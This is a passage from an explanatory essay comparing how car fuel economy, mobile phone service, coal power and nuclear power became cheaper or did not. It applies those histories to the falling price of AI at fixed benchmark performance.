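Even the 60% gain took 26 years. Knittel's average rate of progress at fixed weight and power is a little under 2% a year, and at that rate fuel economy would take about 37 years to double.

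### Fuel prices and standards

Progress was fastest when manufacturers were under pressure to improve fuel economy. Congress responded to the oil embargo by creating the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards, which require each manufacturer's vehicles to reach a minimum average fuel economy. The standard for passenger cars rose from 18 mpg in 1978 to 27.5 mpg in 1985. During that time, when fuel was also expensive, Knittel's measure of progress for cars averaged 3.5% a year, almost double its long-run rate.

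Manufacturers then had little reason to use their improvements to raise fuel economy. Gasoline became 30% cheaper between 1980 and 2004, after inflation, and Knittel told MIT News that "if gas prices are low, consumers are going to want big, fast cars". By the time he wrote, the standard for passenger cars had not risen since 1990. Light trucks had to meet a lower standard, so the shift to SUVs relaxed the overall requirement even without a change in the rules.

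Knittel found that yearly progress in passenger cars had a correlation of 0.71 with the price of gasoline and 0.64 with changes in the fuel-economy standard. The data cover only 26 years, in which high prices and rising standards mostly coincided, and Knittel warns that "it is easy to push these results too far". For light trucks, the correlation with their own standard was close to zero. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins also found a link with energy prices in 1999. Air conditioners became efficient faster when electricity cost more, though natural gas prices had no such effect on water heaters.

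This weakens the second premise of the argument from history, that wide use and competition lead engineers to cut waste. American carmakers competed hard throughout the 1990s, yet fuel economy fell. Competition gives buyers more of what they will pay for, which was fuel economy in 1980 and acceleration in 1995. Knittel favours a higher fuel tax over stricter standards, partly because better mileage makes driving cheaper, so people drive more.

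Standards tightened again after 2007, when the Bush administration adopted a target of 35 mpg by 2020. The Obama administration then set targets of 35.5 mpg by 2016 and, later, 54.5 mpg by 2025. These laboratory figures are well above the EPA's estimates for real driving. The newer rules set a target for each vehicle according to its footprint, the area between its four wheels, so a larger vehicle has an easier target. Average footprint has grown 5% since 2008, but average fuel economy has still improved.

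The federal government has since removed much of the pressure to improve fuel economy. In July 2025 Congress reduced the fines for missing the CAFE standards to zero. In February 2026 the EPA abolished its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles, which had worked much like a fuel economy standard because burning more fuel emits more carbon dioxide. Manufacturers redesign a model about every five years, so the effects will take a while to appear. Their plans for the 2025 model year pointed to 28.1 mpg.

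### The limits of an engine

Physics also limits the efficiency of a gasoline engine, because an engine that turns heat into motion always loses much of the heat. Knittel cites estimates from the manufacturer Isuzu that gasoline engines convert 25 to 30% of the energy in their fuel into useful work and diesel engines 35 to 42%. Even an impossible engine that wasted nothing would therefore cut a gasoline car's fuel use only by a factor of three or four. Cutting it further would require a lighter or more streamlined car, or slower driving.

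Coal-fired power stations are also heat engines, and their long record shows what happens as efficiency nears such a ceiling. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, traced American stations back to 1882. The earliest turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. Average efficiency grew more than tenfold over the following eighty years, then stayed at 32 to 34% for the next fifty. Thermodynamics limits the steam cycles in common use to about 46%, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other parts reduce that by roughly a third.

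Physics only partly explains why the average efficiency of American power stations stopped rising. Some American stations reached 40% in the 1960s, and the averages in Europe and Japan kept rising after the American average stopped. McNerney and colleagues explain that hotter, higher-pressure stations save coal but cost more to build, and that American companies presumably settled where the savings and the extra building costs balanced. A technology can stop getting more efficient well before its physical limit if the next improvement costs more than it saves.

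Car engines have not levelled off so clearly. The EPA reports that the power a gasoline engine produces for its size has grown by about 0.02 horsepower per cubic inch every year for fifty years, with no sign of slowing. But that fixed gain is a shrinking percentage, about 4% of the 1975 level and less than 2% of today's. The forecasting rules for costs assume a constant percentage improvement, so they would have overestimated this trend.

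Electric cars avoid the engine's limit by using a motor, which wastes far less energy, but part of the loss moves to the power station. If the electricity comes from a coal-fired station that loses two thirds of its fuel's energy, a car rated at 100 mpg effectively gets about 33 mpg, before counting losses in the power lines. That is still better than the average new gasoline car, and a cleaner grid improves it. The largest recent gain in vehicle efficiency thus came from replacing the engine, after more than a century of refining it.

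Cars were still at an early, inefficient stage in 1923, yet more than fifty years passed before the average vehicle on American roads used less fuel per mile. The improvement followed an oil embargo and a federal fuel economy standard. Since then, buyers have used a large share of the engineering gains for heavier, faster vehicles instead of fuel savings.

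## Mobile phones: what fell in price and what did not

The argument that new technology gets cheaper fits the mobile phone's early history even better than the Model T's. Motorola built a handheld prototype in 1973 and spent $100 million developing the DynaTAC 8000X and the system that carried its calls, according to the Cooper Hewitt museum's *DynaTAC 8000x Mobile Phone, 1983*. The US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), approved the phone in September 1983. It went on sale the next year for $3,995, about $11,500 in 2023 dollars, and weighed 790 grams, according to the Mobile Phone Museum's *Motorola* page. The battery took ten hours to recharge and provided about half an hour of talk time.

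Calls were expensive too. The MIT economist Jerry Hausman surveyed cellular operators about their prices between 1989 and 1993. His 1997 paper, *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, reports that 160 minutes of calls a month on the cheapest suitable plan cost $55 in Buffalo and $125 in New York, or 34 and 78 cents a minute.

### Handsets

A simple handset for calls and texts now costs well under $100, less than 1% of the DynaTAC's price after inflation. The best phones have become more expensive. Apple sold the first iPhone for $499 in 2007 and the iPhone X for $999 ten years later. *Getting Smart About Phones* (Aizcorbe, Byrne and Sichel, 2019) used data on 1,294 phone models and found that the average price of all smartphones in the United States fell only about 1% a year between 2010 and 2018.

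But the average phone of 2018 was much better than the average phone of 2010. Over roughly the same years, storage grew 29% a year and working memory 33% a year. Economists mostly use two methods to measure how the price of a phone of constant quality changed. The *matched-model* method follows the price of each model for as long as it stays on sale and averages the changes. It can miss progress that arrives with new models, because a new phone has no earlier price to compare with.

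The *hedonic* method estimates how much each feature adds to a phone's price. Aizcorbe and colleagues took all the phones on sale in two neighbouring quarters and fitted an equation of this form:

log(price) = constant + a × log(storage) + b × log(screen size) + other features + d

The "other features" include camera resolution, processor speed, manufacturer and operating system. The term d applies only to phones sold in the later quarter, so it measures how much the price changed for a phone with the same features. Multiplying the changes from 32 pairs of quarters gives a price index for the whole period. Knittel's equation for cars is similar, with fuel economy in place of price.

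| Measure of US smartphone prices, 2010 to 2018 | Average change per year |
|---|---|
| Average price, no adjustment for quality | −1% |
| Matched models, weighted by revenue | −10% |
| Matched models, all counted equally | −19% |
| Hedonic, one value per feature for the whole period | −19.6% |
| Hedonic, values estimated afresh for each pair of quarters | −15.5% |

Aizcorbe and colleagues prefer the last of these estimates because the value of a feature changes over time. Buyers pay extra for a new network generation or operating system when it appears, and less once its successor arrives. The matched-model estimates differ because one large manufacturer released few models and cut their prices slowly. Weighting models by revenue gave that manufacturer more influence.

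At a decline of 15.5% a year, a phone of fixed quality cost about a quarter as much in 2018 as in 2010, while the average buyer paid about 92% as much as before. The other quality-adjusted estimates put the 2018 cost at between 17% and 43% of its 2010 level, depending on the method, all far below the unadjusted figure. The Federal Reserve (2019) compares the pace of decline to that of personal computers in the late 1990s. In AI terms, the adjusted index is a price at fixed performance, and the unadjusted average is closer to frontier cost, since buyers kept moving to better phones.

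Even the unadjusted price is hard to observe, because American carriers used to discount phones for customers who signed a long contract. In an example from Aizcorbe and colleagues, an iPhone 3G cost $199 with a two-year contract or $499 without one, and the carrier could recover the $300 difference by adding $12.50 a month to the bill. Before 2013 such discounts were typically worth $200 to $300. In 2012 more than 36% of what Americans appeared to spend on mobile service was payment for phones.

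### Minutes, messages and gigabytes

The price of a minute of talk fell much further than the price of a phone. The FCC estimated the price per minute by dividing the average monthly bill, excluding data charges, by the number of minutes people talked.

| Year | Minutes per month | Revenue per voice minute | Average monthly bill, including data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 140 | 43.9 cents | $61.49 |
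| 1997 | 117 | 36.6 cents | $42.78 |
| 2001 | 380 | 12.4 cents | $47.37 |
| 2005 | 708 | 6.5 cents | $49.98 |
| 2009 | 696 | 4.9 cents | $48.16 |

The price of a mobile phone minute fell 89% in sixteen years, but the average bill fell only 22%, mostly before 1997. Between 1997 and 2001, the price of a minute fell by two thirds, but people talked more than three times as long, so the average bill rose.

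The same trend was stronger for text messages. Average revenue per message fell from 3.7 cents in 2005 to 1.1 cents in 2008. Americans sent twelve times as many messages, so the carriers' revenue from them almost quadrupled, from $3.0 billion to $11.4 billion. Some of the extra messages came from new subscribers and from younger people who preferred texting, so the lower price was probably not the only cause of the increase.

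The price of data fell even faster. AT&T earned about $1,200 per gigabyte of wireless data in 2008 and about $170 in 2010. By 2023 American carriers were earning about $2 per gigabyte, even counting all their revenue from calls and texts. The *2026 Wireless Affordability Tracker* (2026), published by the trade association CTIA, puts the fall since 2015 at more than 92%. CTIA lobbies for the carriers, but its figure is plausible because calculating it requires only total revenue and total data use. The price per gigabyte fell because data use rose almost fourteenfold while revenue changed little.

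### What the official index left out

The US consumer price index, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of inflation, did not include mobile service until 1998, about fifteen years after the service went on sale. Hausman argued that this omission made telephone service seem to be getting more expensive. The official index for telecommunications rose about 1% a year between 1988 and 1996, while his corrected version, which also counted voicemail, fell 1.35% a year.

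Most of the correction came from treating the arrival of a new product as a price cut. Following the economist John Hicks, Hausman assigned mobile phones a "virtual price" for the period before their launch, just high enough that nobody would buy one. The launch then counts as a fall from that price to the actual one. The gain to consumers depends on how much the keenest customers would have paid, which is difficult to measure, and Hausman's estimates for the mid-1990s ranged from $24 billion to $50 billion a year. *Cellular Telephone, New Products, and the CPI* (Hausman, 1999) later narrowed the estimate of the bias in the official index to between 0.8 and 1.9 percentage points a year.

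The official price index for mobile service fell 4% a year between 2007 and 2018, while an alternative index in *The Increasing Deflationary Influence of Consumer Digital Access Services* (Byrne and Corrado, 2020) fell 41% a year. The alternative index divides spending by the volume of service, measured in data for smartphones and in talk time for simpler phones. Byrne and Corrado suspect that the official index changes slowly because carriers rarely change the price of an existing plan. Carriers sell a better plan instead, and the statisticians adjust for quality only when one plan replaces another in their sample.

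Byrne and Corrado's index probably overstates what customers gained, since it counts every megabyte as equally valuable. An hour of high-definition video uses far more data than an hour of reading messages, but few people would say it is worth proportionally more. A price per gigabyte, like a price per token, is a poor measure of what customers get for their money.

### The monthly bill

Revenue per connection fell from $76.55 a month in 1993 to $33.56 in 2023, according to the FCC's *Mobile Wireless Services*. But by 2023 there were 145 connections for every 100 Americans, because many people had connected watches and tablets as well as phones. Total revenue divided by the population gives a better idea of what people paid. It rose from about $25 a month per person in 2003 to $53 in 2023, an increase of roughly 30% after inflation. Since 2015, spending per person has fallen by about a sixth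 after inflation.

Total wireless revenue rose from $27.5 billion in 1997 to $214.5 billion in 2023, although the official price of wireless service halved and prices in general nearly doubled. Hausman estimated a price elasticity of about −0.5, meaning that a 10% price cut brought in about 5% more subscribers, so a price cut alone would have reduced total spending. In the same analysis, the number of subscribers more than tripled between 1989 and 1993 for reasons other than price, income or population. Coverage was spreading, and more people were learning what a mobile phone was for. AT&T had predicted about 1 million American subscribers in 1999, but there were 42 million by the end of 1996.

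Basic mobile service is now cheap. CTIA puts an inexpensive prepaid plan at about $9 a month, 40% less than five years earlier, before adjusting for inflation. A typical unlimited plan costs $55, down 19% over the same period. The average household spent 1.73% of its budget on mobile service in 2024, a share 15% lower than in 2020.

### Electricity

Each new generation of mobile network, from 2G to 5G, can send more data with the same amount of power. Byrne and Corrado report that 3G and 4G each allowed about ten times as much data per hour as the generation before. But a mast uses much of its electricity to stay switched on, and carriers usually run old and new generations side by side for years. A more efficient generation can therefore raise a carrier's electricity bill at first.

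Total electricity use also depends on traffic. American mobile data traffic rose almost fourteenfold between 2015 and 2024, so electricity per gigabyte would have had to fall by about 93% to keep total use from rising. RCR Wireless' *Cellular by the numbers* (2025) reports that traffic grew about 35% in each of the last three years.

The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's fixed and mobile data networks together used about 220 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2015 and between 260 and 360 in 2022. Internet traffic grew about sevenfold over those years, so electricity use per unit of data fell by around four fifths, but total use rose by roughly a fifth to two thirds. The estimate doesn't separate one mobile generation from another, and the wide range for 2022 shows how uncertain the total is.

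### Why phone service became cheaper

Better chips are the most direct cause of falling prices that phones and AI share. Cheaper chips made handsets more capable and network equipment less expensive, and AI runs on chips that benefit from some of the same improvements. Byrne and Corrado cite earlier work that found the price of information technology equipment fell about 13% a year between 1986 and 2015.

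*Radio capacity* is particular to phones. A carrier can use only the frequencies the government licenses to it, and Hausman describes severe congestion in Los Angeles and New York in the late 1980s. More spectrum and better ways of encoding signals let each mast carry many more calls. AI doesn't depend on radio spectrum, but better software lets one chip serve more requests, much as better encoding lets one mast carry more calls.

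Phone companies also spread large fixed costs over a growing number of customers. Motorola's $100 million would come to $1,000 a phone across 100,000 buyers but only $1 across 100 million. American carriers have invested $705 billion in their networks and paid another $233 billion for spectrum, according to the trade site Telecompetitor, and in 2023 they had 558 million connections to spread the cost over. Once a mast is running, another call costs almost nothing until the mast is full. Training an AI model is also a fixed cost, but inference is not. Once a provider's chips are busy, serving twice as many requests takes about twice as many chips, unless each request needs less computing.

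Competition accounted for much of the remaining fall in price, but only after the government allowed it. Hausman estimates that the FCC took seven to ten years longer than necessary to license mobile service. The FCC then admitted just two carriers to each city, expecting them to compete on price. Handsets got cheaper, but industry observers noticed that calls did not, according to *Pricing Patterns of Cellular Phones and Phonecalls*. In early 1993 about 10 million subscribers were paying more than $68 a month, according to testimony from that January summarised in LegiStorm's *Cellular Service Competition* (1993).

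In 1995 the FCC predicted that releasing more spectrum would bring in new companies and lower prices. New carriers began service from the mid-1990s onward, and RCR Wireless quoted an analyst who found that median prices fell about 50% between 1996 and 1998, though revenue per customer fell only about 15%. The price of a minute then dropped by more than 20% a year until 2001. The new carriers used digital networks with more capacity, so it is impossible to tell from the timing how much of the fall came from competition and how much from technology.

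Unlike mobile operators, AI companies need no spectrum licence, so customers did not have to wait for a regulator to let competitors in. Any company with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters). The supply of chips is more concentrated, as Amazon's chief executive has complained.

### How much a customer can use

A phone call lasts only as long as people want to talk, and a text message holds only so many characters, so people buy a limited amount even when the price is close to zero. Average talk time peaked at 769 minutes a month in 2007, about 25 minutes a day, and then declined although minutes were still getting cheaper. Once people were talking as much as they wanted, cheaper minutes reduced what they spent on calls, and in 2009 the carriers' voice revenue fell for the first time, from $118 billion to $113 billion.

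Mobile data use has a looser limit. The time people spent on their smartphones levelled off after 2013, but the data they used per hour kept rising as apps and video needed more. Carriers can still sell unlimited plans at a flat price because a customer can watch only one screen at a time, and only while awake.

When tokens get cheaper, an AI task can use many more of them. A reasoning model can work longer on the same question, check its answer or try several approaches, and an AI agent can run for hours unattended. How much computation a task uses depends on how good an answer the customer wants and will pay for. A customer who needs the same routine job done to the same standard every month has no reason to buy extra computation, so that customer's bill could fall as bills for voice calls did.

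## Technologies that did not get cheaper

A fairer test than cars and mobile phones would use technologies that were not chosen for their success. Farmer and Lafond's list of 66 technologies comes close, because they chose them mainly by what data they could find. However, they dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement and tested their forecasts on the other 53.

The 13 technologies were crude oil, motor gasoline, onshore gas pipelines, combined-cycle gas power, nuclear electricity, Brazilian ethanol, American corn, refined cane sugar, magnesium, the gas cooker and three industrial chemicals. The cost of nuclear electricity rose fastest, by an average of about 14% a year (0.13 in logarithmic terms) over a 20-year record.

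A technology could get somewhat cheaper and still fail this test, because the test compares the average yearly fall in price with the size of the yearly ups and downs. American corn and American milk both got about 2% cheaper a year. Milk passed because its yearly shocks were also about 2%, but corn's were 17%, large enough to produce a 2% trend by chance. Some of the 13 may therefore have been getting cheaper slowly, with erratic prices. Others had no visible trend, such as gasoline, whose average yearly change rounds to zero, and crude oil, which got slightly more expensive.

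Dropping the 13 technologies that had not become cheaper suited Farmer and Lafond's purpose, which was to learn how well anyone can forecast a technology that is already improving. But the other 53 are not evidence that technologies in general get cheaper, since they were kept in the sample only because they did. The full list supports the weaker claim that about four in five technologies with usable cost records got cheaper. The share is probably lower for technologies at large, because of the bias in which products have cost records.

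### Coal-fired electricity

Coal power got cheaper for most of a century and then stopped. McNerney and colleagues, whose data on the efficiency of American power stations came up in connection with car engines, also worked out why the cost changed. They split the cost of a kilowatt-hour into three parts:

cost = (price of the energy in delivered coal ÷ efficiency) + (construction cost per kilowatt × yearly repayment rate ÷ hours of full use per year) + operation and maintenance

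The first part is fuel and the second is capital. Adjusted for inflation, the total fell 90% between 1902 and 1970, then rose 57% by 2006. Negative shares in the table mark causes that moved the total in the opposite direction from the overall change.

| Cause | Share of the fall, 1902–1970 | Share of the rise, 1970–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 55% | 1% |
| Hours of use | 26% | −5% |
| Construction cost | 12% | 88% |
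| Operation and maintenance | 11% | 10% |
| Interest rate | −1% | 13% |
| Price, transport and energy content of coal | −4% | −7% |

The two largest causes of the fall in cost, rising efficiency and longer hours of use, both had limits. Efficiency levelled off in the 1960s. Hours of use had grown because the first power stations mostly lit streets for a few hours a night, while later ones also supplied homes and factories by day. Modern stations already produce 70 to 80% of what they could if they never stopped, which limits further gains.

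Construction costs then turned upward, doubling between 1970 and 1987. Part of the increase came from new laws that required power companies to control pollution from 1970. An earlier study estimated that equipment to remove sulphur added about 15% to costs and cooling towers added 6%. Plants also got smaller and took longer to build, but much of the increase remains unexplained. Some of the extra money paid for cleaner air, a benefit that isn't reflected in the cost of a kilowatt-hour.

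The price of coal has shown no long-term trend, and after inflation coal cost about as much in the 2010s as in 1890. McNerney and colleagues suggest that this is typical of a *commodity*, a raw material that people buy and sell in bulk. If its price were certain to fall steeply for decades, traders could make easy profits by betting on the fall, and their trades would change the price until the opportunity disappeared. Better mining methods may also have lowered the price of coal by about as much as the exhaustion of the easiest seams raised it.

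The price of coal limits how cheap coal power can get. As power stations became more efficient, they needed less coal per kilowatt-hour, so fuel costs could fall even if the price of coal did not. Raising average efficiency from 33% to 43% today would cut fuel costs by only 23%. Fuel and capital now each make up a little under half of the total cost, so halving construction costs would cut the cost of electricity by less than a quarter.

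### Nuclear power

The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, two years before solar cells had their first practical use, on a satellite. By 2013 the price of solar modules had fallen by a factor of about 2,330. Farmer and Lafond's chart shows that the cost of electricity from American nuclear plants rose by a factor of two or three.

Construction accounts for most of the cost of nuclear power. Analysts usually state it as an *overnight cost*, which is what the plant would cost if it were built instantly and the owner paid no interest. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimated a learning rate of −115% from the overnight costs of 107 American plants, meaning that the cost of a new plant more than doubled with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity. Official guidelines had assumed that costs would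 fall by a few per cent per doubling.

Safety regulation is the most common explanation for the rising cost of nuclear plants, particularly the rules that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Workers installed steel and concrete much more slowly in 1980 than in 1979. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the rise in the cost of the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, between 1976 and 2017 to safety inspectors and checks interrupting work. That figure depends on their judgement about the cause of each change, and it leaves out redesigns made partly for safety. But regulation can't be the only cause. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, point out that 40% of American cancellations came before the accident.

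The organisation of the work also affected costs. For one standard reactor design, 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, according to Eash-Gates and colleagues. Interviews with construction workers found that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked tools or materials, or because crews got in one another's way. Workers at two recent American projects placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than in the industry's cost guidelines.

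A third explanation is that companies kept building different plants instead of repeating one. Costs rose even within each of the four most widely built American designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. But plants with the same reactor could still differ in their other buildings, their sites and the rules in force during construction.

Building bigger reactors made these problems worse. Power companies expected them to cost less per watt, but bigger projects take longer to build on site, sometimes more than a decade, and the owner pays interest throughout. Overnight costs, which leave out that interest, understate how expensive nuclear power became.

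Some countries did better. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found "no inherent cost escalation trend". In South Korea, where a single company designs, builds and runs the reactors, costs fell. AEI, an American think tank, estimates that the country's most recent reactor cost about 40% less than its first, even after a partial rebound in costs.

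Koomey and colleagues replied that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures came from the utility and had not been independently audited. They also objected that nobody could check the data. The Breakthrough Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, now offers the figures for download, but that doesn't resolve the objection about auditing.

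China is the more important exception because it has built so much. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* that its construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly stable, while American costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. The B1M, a construction news outlet, puts a new Chinese plant at about $2 per watt, an American one at up to $15, and French plants at about twice the Chinese price. But Liu and colleagues have since explained that their French figure of $4 per watt was a lower bound and that France's state auditors estimated more than $10 in 2025.

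Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in China's nuclear costs to stable rules, cheap state finance and, above all, replacing imported parts with Chinese ones, some of which cost half as much. A country can make that switch only once, which may be why costs fell and then levelled off. China's experience shows that nuclear power need not keep getting more expensive, but even after more than 50 reactors, its costs have not fallen steadily as those of solar panels did.

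### Survivorship bias

*Survivorship bias* is the mistake of judging a group only by the members that lasted. People remember the car and the mobile phone because they use them, while a technology that stayed expensive often disappears and leaves no price record. One way to avoid the bias is to find a list of promising technologies written before their outcomes were known.

*MIT Technology Review* publishes lists of ten technologies that it expects to have a profound effect on the economy. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked up the sales, mostly for 2015, of the 40 technologies chosen in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. Four had sales above $10 billion: data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. Eight had sales between $1 billion and $10 billion, seven between $100 million and $1 billion, and 14 below $100 million. The remaining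 seven were too vaguely defined to measure. The magazine had missed smartphones, cloud computing and six other technologies whose sales passed $10 billion.

Funk measured sales, not cost, so a small market doesn't prove that a product failed to get cheaper. Ten to fifteen years may also be too short a period to judge by. MIT Technology Review said in *The Thinking Behind the 10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2017) that when it made mistakes, it was more often too early than wrong. Natural language processing, the field that later produced ChatGPT, was on the 2001 list and had a market of only $1 billion to $5 billion when Funk checked. But even allowing for late successes, most technologies on the list did not follow the path of the mobile phone.

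Funk's explanation for the successes is more encouraging for AI. Nearly all the big markets, including those the magazine missed, grew out of rapid improvement in electronic components and the internet. Many of the failures came from university research that did not build on any rapidly improving component.

### What fast improvers have in common

Of the 66 technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, only five got cheaper by more than about 11% a year: DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes. The histories above suggest that four traits separate technologies like these from slower ones.

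The first is **small standard units made in large numbers**. Koomey and colleagues contrast nuclear reactors, which companies tried to make cheaper by building each one larger, with solar panels and wind turbines, which got cheaper as factories made more of them. A factory that makes millions of panels can try a new method and measure the result soon afterwards, while a reactor builder waits years to learn whether a change worked, and by then the rules, workers and site may be different.

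Electronics have improved faster than other technologies largely because their parts could be made smaller. A smaller transistor is faster, uses less power and costs less to make. Engineers can store or read a piece of information with less and less material, but a kilowatt-hour of electricity is a fixed amount of energy, and a car must be large enough to hold its passengers.

**Few interacting parts** also help, and there is a mathematical model of why. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, treat a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. At every attempt to improve it, an engineer picks one component and tries a random alternative, which also changes the cost of the components that depend on it. The engineer keeps the change only if the affected components cost less in total. After many attempts, the cost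 follows a version of Wright's law:

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

Here d is the number of components that each change affects, including the one the engineer picked, and γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. If γ is 1 and each change affects only one component (d = 1), the cost halves each time the number of attempts doubles. If each change affects three components, each doubling cuts the cost by about 21%, close to the typical learning rate. If each change affects ten, each doubling cuts the cost by only about 7%, because a random change is much less likely to lower the total cost of ten linked components than the cost of one.

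The total number of components doesn't affect this long-run rate, so a chip with billions of transistors doesn't improve more slowly for having so many. But when some components have more links than others, the one that improves most slowly eventually makes up most of the cost. Progress then comes in occasional jumps separated by long pauses.

The model is a simplification, because real engineers don't choose changes at random. It also can't explain why nuclear plants became more expensive, since an engineer in the model always rejects a change that raises the cost. Real builders sometimes have to accept such a change, for example when a safety rule requires it.

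The last trait is **no dependence on a scarce commodity**. Coal power shows how such dependence can keep a technology from getting cheaper. Many of the technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped are commodities, such as crude oil and corn, or are made largely from them, such as gasoline and ethanol.

### Applying the tests to AI

AI is a combination of technologies, and its parts do very differently on these tests.

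| Part of AI | Small standard units | Room to miniaturise | Few interacting parts | No scarce commodity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Yes, but less than before | Unclear | Mostly |
| Software | Yes, copies are almost free | Yes, smaller models can replace larger ones | No | Yes |
| Electricity supply | Solar panels and batteries, but not large power stations | Little | Depends on the source | Solar and wind, but not gas |
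| Data-centre construction | Partly | No | Fewer than in a nuclear plant | No |

Chips have the best record of getting cheaper. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistors got about 39% cheaper a year and memory chips about 36%. Those figures are historical, however, and an AI chip is much larger and more elaborate than a single transistor. Manufacturers have already shrunk transistors so far that each further step needs more expensive factories. Raw material prices have little effect on the cost of chips, since most of that cost is in processing. But only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a shortage of factory capacity can keep prices high for years.

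**Software** has no raw material and costs almost nothing to copy, so a better method can reach every user within days. Developers can also test many ideas on small models before paying for a large one, much as a factory can experiment on one batch. But a model's design, its training data, and the code that runs it on a particular chip all affect one another, so a change that helps one may hurt another. Nobody has counted these links well enough to give a value for d, and McNerney and Farmer's group warn that the value depends on how finely one divides a design into parts.

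**Electricity supply** includes technologies that have improved quickly and others that have improved slowly. Solar modules have been getting cheaper for decades, and batteries share the advantages of small size and mass production. Data centres need power day and night, so a solar supply also needs storage or a backup. Gas-fired power stations burn a fuel whose price has shown no long-term fall, and combined-cycle gas power is among the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped. Liu and colleagues report that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also investing in nuclear power for their data centres. Nuclear power in the United States has the worst record on the list.

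**Data-centre construction**, like nuclear construction, takes a great deal of labour to assemble a large project on site from steel and concrete. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that American construction workers in general installed about 14% less material per hour at the end of the study period than at the start, so there is little reason to expect buildings to get cheaper by themselves. But a data centre is much simpler than a reactor. It needs no containment building, it consists largely of repeated halls of identical equipment, and many of its parts can be made in factories.

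Buildings and electricity could therefore limit how cheap AI becomes even if chips keep improving. Suppose chips account for 60% of the cost of running a model, and buildings and electricity for the other 40%. If the chips needed for a given amount of computing get 30% cheaper every year but use as much power as before, the total cost falls 18% in the first year and only 8% in the fifth. By then chips make up a fifth of that cost.

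The total cost of a task could keep falling by 30% a year if the chips also used 30% less power each year for the same work. A data centre's size and cost depend largely on how much power it must supply and how much heat it must remove, so each task would need less of the building as well as less electricity. Coal stations benefited in the same way while their efficiency was rising. Once it stopped rising, the cost of electricity depended on the price of coal and the cost of construction.

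## How fast the price of a given level of AI performance is falling

AI companies publish their prices, so outsiders can measure how fast AI is getting cheaper without knowing the companies' costs. Several groups have tracked the price of a fixed level of performance, and all found that it is falling, but their estimates range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Prices also fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, so an estimate depends on how recently models first reached the chosen scores.

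### How the measurement works

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score on it.
2. For each date, find the cheapest model on sale that reaches the score.
3. Multiply the number of tokens that model uses by its price per token. This gives the cost of a question, or of the whole benchmark.
4. Fit a trend to the costs. Researchers usually draw a straight line through the logarithms, which assumes the generalized Moore's law, and read the yearly fall from the slope.

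Early studies skipped the third step and compared prices per token. The table tracks the price of matching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark of hard science questions. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, published the data in 2025.

| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Its score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
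| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi-4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell almost 290-fold in the first fourteen months and then hardly changed over the next seven. Epoch AI's trend line through all six data points falls 40-fold a year, but a line from the first price to the last would fall about 27-fold a year. When only a handful of models set the price, the estimated rate depends a good deal on how a researcher fits the trend.

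### The first estimates

The best-known early estimate, that the price falls tenfold a year, comes from *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), a post for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Appenzeller measured performance with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and took old prices from archived web pages. When GPT-3 became publicly available in November 2021, it was the only model that could score 42%, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, matched that score for $0.06 per million tokens, a thousandfold fall. A score of 83% first became possible with GPT-4's release in March 2023, and its price fell 62-fold in twenty months, or about twelvefold a year. Three months after the post appeared, Sam Altman also claimed a tenfold yearly fall.

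In March 2025 Epoch AI extended the test to six benchmarks and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Judging by its fitted prices, the slowest fall was for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and the fastest was for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. The 900-fold figure is based on only four models, all released within seven months. Over that time the price dropped from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens, a little over 60-fold, which is roughly 900-fold if the same pace lasted a whole year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not persist. The data behind the estimate end in March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

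Both estimates are now mostly of historical interest because they track the price per token, which reasoning models have made a poor guide to cost. The lead researcher on Epoch AI's 2025 estimate explained in a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, that these models become more accurate as users spend more on running them. A model with a single price per token can therefore have several scores, each with its own cost. For example, a new model may match its predecessor's best score with a tenth of the tokens if the user tells it to think only briefly.

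### Pricing the whole benchmark

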